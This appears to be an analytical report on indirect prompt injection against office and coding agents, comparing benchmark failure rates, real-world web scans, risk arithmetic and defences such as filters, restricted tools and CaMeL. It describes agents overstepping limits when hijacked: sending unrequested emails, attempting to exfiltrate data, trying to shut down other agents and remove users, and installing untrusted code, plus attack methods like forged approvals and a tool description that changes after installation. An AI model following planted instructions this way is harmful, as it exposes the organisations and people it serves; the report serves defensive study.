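*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) describes Alice's test of eight models on 147 office scenarios. The scenarios cover seven kinds of work, including finance, law and customer support, across seven industries. Experts wrote the original attacks and checked the finished scenarios.

In one scenario, a legal assistant has to summarise a business deal. The other side's cover memo falsely claims that certain legal advice is no longer confidential. The assistant should leave that advice out, but seven of the eight models included it.

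Each model attempted every scenario three times. A jury of eight AI models scored each run for security from 0 to 10, and a model failed a scenario if any of its runs scored below 7.0. In May 2026, the average model failed 75% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, failing 58%, while the others failed between 67% and 88%.

The three-run rule raises the failure rate, but at most triples it. If the average model failed 75% of scenarios, it must have failed at least 25% of individual runs, which is still far above most of the other single-attempt rates.

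The pass mark explains little of the failure rate either, at least for the weaker models. In a later re-test, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro averaged 3.29 for security and failed 70% of scenarios. Every run in the scenarios it passed scored at least 7, so its runs in the failed scenarios must have averaged below 2, which means the jury scored most of them far below the pass mark.

The remaining explanations are the attacks and what the jury considered insecure. Alice's scenarios include requests that go slightly beyond the task and false claims of authority, which can look like ordinary business. To resist the legal memo, an assistant has to doubt a claim that may sound plausible. *A 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection*, a forum post, describes a test designed to isolate this effect by keeping the model, tool, task and recipient the same and changing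 only whether the injection looked like a trap. The post argues that an agent's security depends partly on how well the attacker hides the intent.

A low security score also doesn't necessarily mean that an attack succeeded. In *LivePI*, the judge model separately assesses whether the agent followed unsafe instructions, or took concrete steps towards them, and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Alice's jury gives a single security score, so the failure rate may include both data theft and less serious lapses. The three-run rule makes the jury's errors matter more, because one mistaken low score is enough to fail a scenario.

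Alice re-tested newer models by August, and most models no longer failed quite so often.

| Model | Scenarios failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54 | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 57% |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 88 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93 | 65% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 100 | 70% |

In the re-test, three of the seven models passed most scenarios. Cohen and Segal's text gives Opus 4.8 a failure rate of 17%, but their table lists 35 failures and a rate of 24%. The table is probably right, because its counts and percentages agree for all seven models if the re-test had 143 scenarios. The drop from 58% for Opus 4.6 to 24% for Opus 4.8 is still a large improvement, though smaller than the threefold reduction Cohen and Segal describe.

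For the models in both tests, Alice and PromptArmor reported fairly similar failure rates. Kimi K3 failed 44% of Alice's scenarios and 31.4% of PromptArmor's cases. GPT-5.6 failed 38% and 33.3%, respectively, although Alice seems to have used the Pro version of Sol. The firms' scoring differs too much for the similarity to confirm either firm's figures, but both firms found that these models failed often, using separately written office attacks.

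### Six small models and a restricted mail tool

An independent test in October 2026 had a more reassuring result, though for reasons that had little to do with the models. Mikhalev (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evals*, ran six small open models in an office agent with no internet connection. Each model attempted 15 tasks three times. Some tasks involved quarterly reports with hidden instructions, which gave each model 12 chances to follow one.

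| Model | Hidden instructions obeyed | Attempts to send data outside | Unrequested emails to colleagues | Data sent outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 1B | 6 of 12 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 of 12 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 3 of 12 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6 of 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 1 of 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 1 of 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

No data left the company because the mail tool accepted only company addresses. The software also prevented some models from writing any other address. When Mikhalev removed this restriction on writing addresses in another run, the smaller Granite model tried 37 times to send email outside the company, and the mail tool rejected every attempt.

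Qwen3.5 2B never obeyed a hidden instruction, but it tried to send data outside 18 times because users asked it to. A test of injection resistance would have missed these attempts and given it a perfect score. Mikhalev therefore argues that companies should check what an agent's tools allow before relying on a model's score.

The restriction didn't prevent every harm. The models sent 47 emails to colleagues nobody had asked them to contact, and a confidential report can do damage inside a company too. Many office agents also have to write to customers and suppliers, so they couldn't use such a strict rule. Mikhalev designed the system under test, and 12 chances per model are too few for a precise rate. But the small sample matters less for the refusals, because they don't depend on how often a model is fooled.

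*TRUSTFALL* (2026), a small April test that simulates three connected business systems, offers some reassurance about the models themselves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took no harmful actions in any of the 30 scenarios. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 took harmful actions in five scenarios, and in one of these, a forged approval hidden in a name field led to a $62,000 purchase order. Only ten of the scenarios involved injection, so by the 3/*n* rule, the two larger models' true failure rates on injection could be as high as about 30%.

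### What the testers have to gain

Security firms have a reason to publish alarming attack success rates. PromptArmor promotes FrontierBreach as having the leading rates against every developer's models. A firm that competes on that measure will prefer attacks that work. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but it makes the average success rate a poor estimate of everyday risk.

Alice sells protection to companies that use agents, and training material to companies that build them. In *Train and Evaluate Safer, More Capable Agents*, it advertises simulated workplaces for training, including one for indirect injection against online sellers. Cohen and Segal say the firm is already helping leading developers improve their results. In an earlier benchmark of safety filters, Alice named its own product the most reliable choice for large companies.

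Developers benefit from low attack success rates, and they decide which results to publish. VentureBeat found that Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 claimed stronger resistance to injection but gave no number. Another developer published only one score, 0.963, for resisting known attacks in one kind of agent work. VentureBeat warned against comparing that score with the 31.5% of browsing attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's test used an attacker who adapted to the model. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding, a result it had little commercial reason to publicise.

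PromptArmor gains from showing that agents are vulnerable, but it has no obvious reason to favour Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, so its commercial interest probably distorts the overall level of these rates more than the comparison between models. Its results agree with OpenAI's description of Astra as significantly more resistant than Sol. From Sol to Astra, failures fell about fourfold on FrontierBreach, compared with threefold on the Gray Swan benchmark and 18-fold in OpenAI's own test.

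## Does a small remaining success rate still matter in use?

A small remaining success rate matters most for organisations whose agents read a lot of outside material, and for any agent that could do serious damage if hijacked once. The risk depends heavily on how many hostile items reach the agent and how effective they are, and nobody knows either well.

Real attackers usually lack the inside knowledge and the 200 tries per scenario that Anthropic's automated attacker gets, so they should succeed less often than it does. But Anthropic also points out that an attacker doesn't have to pick a target. One hostile passage on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. An attacker willing to hijack anyone can therefore get 200 tries by targeting 200 companies once each.

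### An invented example

Suppose an organisation's agents read a million emails, pages and documents a day, one item in 10,000 carries an attack, and 0.2% of attacks work. These numbers are invented, although 0.2% is also the single-attempt rate against Claude Opus 5 on the July Gray Swan benchmark. Then

hijackings per day = items read × share that are hostile × share of attacks that work = 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.002 = 0.2.

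The agents meet 100 attacks a day, and one succeeds about every five days, or 73 times a year.

A tenfold change in any of the three numbers changes the result tenfold, so it matters how far each could be from its invented value. The organisation can count the items its agents read, but the hostile share is much harder to estimate. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found injections on about one in 124,000 of the web addresses they searched. By contrast, the security company Check Point reported that detections of indirect injection had reached nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). The success rate varies almost as widely, from 0.1% for one attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 on the September Gray Swan benchmark to 91% for the stronger coding attacker against Opus 5.

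| Change to the example | Attacks per day | Successful hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | One every 5 days |
| 1,000 items a day | 0.1 | One every 14 years |
| One hostile item in 124,000 | 8 | One every 2 months |
| One hostile item in 100 | 10,000 | 20 a day |
| 0.1% of attacks work | 100 | One every 10 days |
| 91% of attacks work | 100 | 91 a day |

The hostile share and the quality of the attacks have the widest ranges, but combining the worst value of each would be a mistake, because crude attacks are easy to send in bulk but seldom fool a strong model, while an attack that works 91% of the time takes effort to build. The 100 daily attacks might consist of 99 that never work and one that works 20% of the time. That mix also gives one hijacking every five days on average, but all of the risk comes from a single careful attacker, so blocking the other 99 attacks would not reduce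 it.

Real attacks also tend to be copies of each other. In the web scan, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Suppose the organisation receives 100 copies of one new attack each day, and one attack in 500 works every time while the rest always fail. The average is still 0.2 hijackings a day, but 100 happen on a single day, typically after more than a year with none. A year without a hijacking would then be weak evidence that the agents are safe.

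### What real attackers have done so far

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 typical injection phrases among 1.2 billion addresses. After removing harmless matches, such as tutorials, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, across 285 of the 24.8 million hosts. Site operators had planted about 80% of the injections on their own sites.

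Most of the injections had little to do with theft. In a count that included some further pages from two other search services, the researchers classed 8,894 injections as attempts to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information, and 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a job applicant. Only 13, on ten pages, tried to extract secrets or a system's instructions.

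If those ten pages were the only danger, agents reading a million random web pages a day would meet one about every four months. At a 0.2% success rate, they would be hijacked about once every 160 years. This greatly understates the risk to an office, because an attacker who wants a company's files can email the company. A search for stock phrases also misses attacks that read like ordinary business correspondence, the kind that did well in the office tests.

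The researchers also tried the injections on 13 models asked to summarise the pages. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when given the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which shows the model where each piece of text came from, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

Google searched the same archive and also found mostly pranks, attempts to manipulate search results and efforts to keep AI agents away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only the percentage, so the absolute increase could be small.

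Check Point's detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, a much faster increase. The company sells security products, and a detection isn't necessarily an attack. When Google searched for common injection phrases, most of the matches were articles and teaching material about injection. Still, what office agents read is more like the prompts inside companies than like random web pages, so the true share for an office could be well above one in 124,000.

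None of these counts shows that an agent obeyed the text or that anyone lost anything. Most of the successful thefts described publicly, including those from Claude Cowork and Copilot Cowork, were demonstrations by researchers on their own accounts. In a real incident, malware left an instruction file for coding agents on a customer's computer, but Forever Security's account doesn't establish that an agent followed it. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. According to a review of archived posts described by The Hacker News (2026), all attempts to spread injections from agent to agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had failed.

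Many websites publish a file that tells AI agents how to use the site. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers found 120 such files, on the sites of large companies and defence contractors, pointing to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put harmless test programs there. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one, and a few dozen more followed. Coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had installed the programs. The test shows that agents inside large companies act on text from the open web, and a criminal could have registered the same names. It wasn't prompt injection in the strict sense, because the site owners had written the files in good faith.

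The lack of documented harm is encouraging, but a successful theft can leave only normal-looking records, so some victims may not know it happened. Attackers also had less reason to try when few agents could do anything useful for them. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

### Filters on the way in, checks on the way out

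Products add safeguards to the model, and these can change the result more than a new model does. Anthropic tested two such safeguards. Its probes inspect what a tool returns, such as a file or a web page, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the results with extended thinking.

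| Test and safeguard | Model | Successful attempts: without → with | Scenarios broken: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Browsing, auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
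| Browsing, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |

The probes stopped about two-thirds of the successful coding attacks on both models. In the invented example, that would lengthen the time between hijackings from five days to about 16. In computer use, the probes stopped under a third of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8.

Auto mode had a much larger effect. With it, the older Opus 4.8 let through one attack in 1,290, while the newer Opus 5 without it let through about 48 in 1,290. Eight months earlier, Anthropic's safeguards were far weaker. Anthropic reported that, in a different browser test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

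By the 3/*n* rule, the true attack success rate against Opus 5 could still be as high as 2.3% despite the zero result, and that limit applies only to similar attacks. The attacks came from a fixed, curated set of environments, and although Anthropic calls the test adaptive, it doesn't describe anyone rewriting them to get past auto mode. Adaptive attackers beat every filter that Nasr and colleagues tried, and the stronger coding attacker still succeeded 12.80% of the time against Fable 5.1 with injection filters on.

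Rehberger's August attack, in which Opus 5's own program loaded the attacker's code, got past auto mode in another way. A reader pointed out to Willison (2026) that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called this a "confused environment attack". A filter that looks for planted instructions may find nothing to flag in such an attack.

Safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. In the invented example, 999,900 of the million daily items are harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, ten for every real attack. If the filter blocked those items, the agents would miss about 1,000 genuine messages or pages a day, and if it sent them to a person for review, the reviewer would soon come to expect false alarms.

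### Limiting the damage when the model is fooled

Schneier and several co-authors describe an attack as seven stages, from the first injection to the final theft or fraud. In *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection*, Heaton (2026) summarises their advice as assuming the first stage will succeed and making the later ones difficult. The main ways to do this all make the system somewhat less useful.

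**Least access** means giving an agent only the files, tools and permissions its task needs. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents in healthcare, describes a case in which an outsider persuaded an agent to keep its rules in an online document that the outsider could edit. Later edits led the agent to try to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. Without permission to remove users, the agent could not have removed anyone from the server. Least access also makes an agent less flexible, because nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended task will need. For example, an assistant that can see only this week's mail can't find a contract sent last year.

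**Restricted connections** stop an agent from contacting addresses outside an approved list. Willison's post on the Rehberger attack recommends this for coding agents that run unattended, along with isolating them from the rest of the computer and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. This would probably have kept the test programs in the live experiment from contacting the researchers' server, even if the agents had still installed them. But programmers want agents to look up documentation and download new libraries, and every address approved for that purpose is another that an attack could use, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork.

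Human approval works best when limited to a few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. If the organisation's agents asked for approval 1,000 times a day and each answer took 15 seconds, staff would spend more than four hours a day answering. With one hijacking every five days, they would be looking for one bad request in 5,000, assuming the hijacked agent asked at all. Attackers can also exploit approval the user has already given. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration in which a malicious add-on changed its own description after installation, causing the agent to misuse a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved and send the user's messages to the attacker.

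CaMeL, a defense described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), goes further by separating untrusted data from decisions. It divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second extracts what the program needs from emails or web pages, such as a date or an address, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. One rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

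A planted instruction therefore can't add a step to the program, however it is worded. In the email example from the start of this report, it couldn't mark the deadline message as read unless the program already included that step. It might still get the second model to leave the deadline out of the summary, because that requires no action. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest drop, but AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short and most have steps that a model can plan in advance.

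Preventing outside text from influencing an agent's actions makes the agent less useful when the right action depends on what a message says. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should act on it. A design that never lets outside text influence an action protects the company from forged approvals but also makes the agent ignore genuine ones.

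### Can anyone solve it?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* notes that OpenAI's March 2026 guidance compared the problem to social engineering and did not claim that any single detector or model change could remove the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security group OWASP, called injection an unsolved architectural problem at a security conference in June, because everything reaches the model in one stream.

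Research into how models tell speakers apart supports this view. The July issue of Schneier's *Crypto-Gram* quotes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which found that models recognise a user's message or a tool's output partly by its style, not just its label. A model can therefore mistake other text for a user's message if it is written in the same style. The paper predicts that defence will remain a game of "whack-a-mole" unless models achieve what it calls genuine role perception. It leaves open whether better training could achieve this.

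Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even perfect labels wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can always invent a context in which a harmful action would be right, such as the forged approval. An agent that can't check the claim will sometimes be fooled if it trusts such claims, and will sometimes refuse genuine requests if it rejects them.

Experiments show that the difficulty of telling an injection from an ordinary request is more than theoretical. In one, researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made an ordinary request. Two of Meta's injection filters, which were built to find cruder attacks, performed at about chance in telling the versions apart. When the user had asked only for a summary, a Llama model still replied to 54.0% of the emails claiming authority.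 SecAlign, a version of the model trained against injection, replied to 88.2%. In another test, fixed attacks fooled an email assistant less than 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that kept changing the context succeeded 96.7% of the time.

The argument is informal, and it assumes the agent can't check whether the refund request was approved. A human clerk faces the same problem and can phone the head of department, and an agent could look up the approval in a system that outsiders can't edit. So the argument rules out a perfect defence that relies on reading the message alone, but it doesn't set a minimum for how often attacks must succeed.

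Optimists point to the Opus 5 results. The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved injection for browser agents, but noted that the attack success rate was zero only with auto mode on. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* gives a longer version of the quotation, in which Cherny adds that the success rate drops to "~0" with all the layers of defence.

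Schneier (2026), writing in *Crypto-Gram* on July 31, accepted part of both positions: preventing injection is "impossible in the general case", but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. These claims are compatible because the pessimists mean a guarantee that holds however clever the attacker is, like the one programmers have against SQL injection, while the optimists mean a success rate low enough to accept. No test score can provide the guarantee, since a test covers only the attacks in it. The July results came close to an acceptable rate for the attacks Anthropic tried. Six weeks later, the stronger coding attacker succeeded 91% of the time against the same model without those safeguards, which shows how much the rate depends on the attacker.

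Whether a rate is low enough also depends on how much harm one successful attack does. An organisation might accept 73 hijackings a year if each one spoiled a summary of public web pages, but a hospital whose agents could send out patient records could not accept even one.
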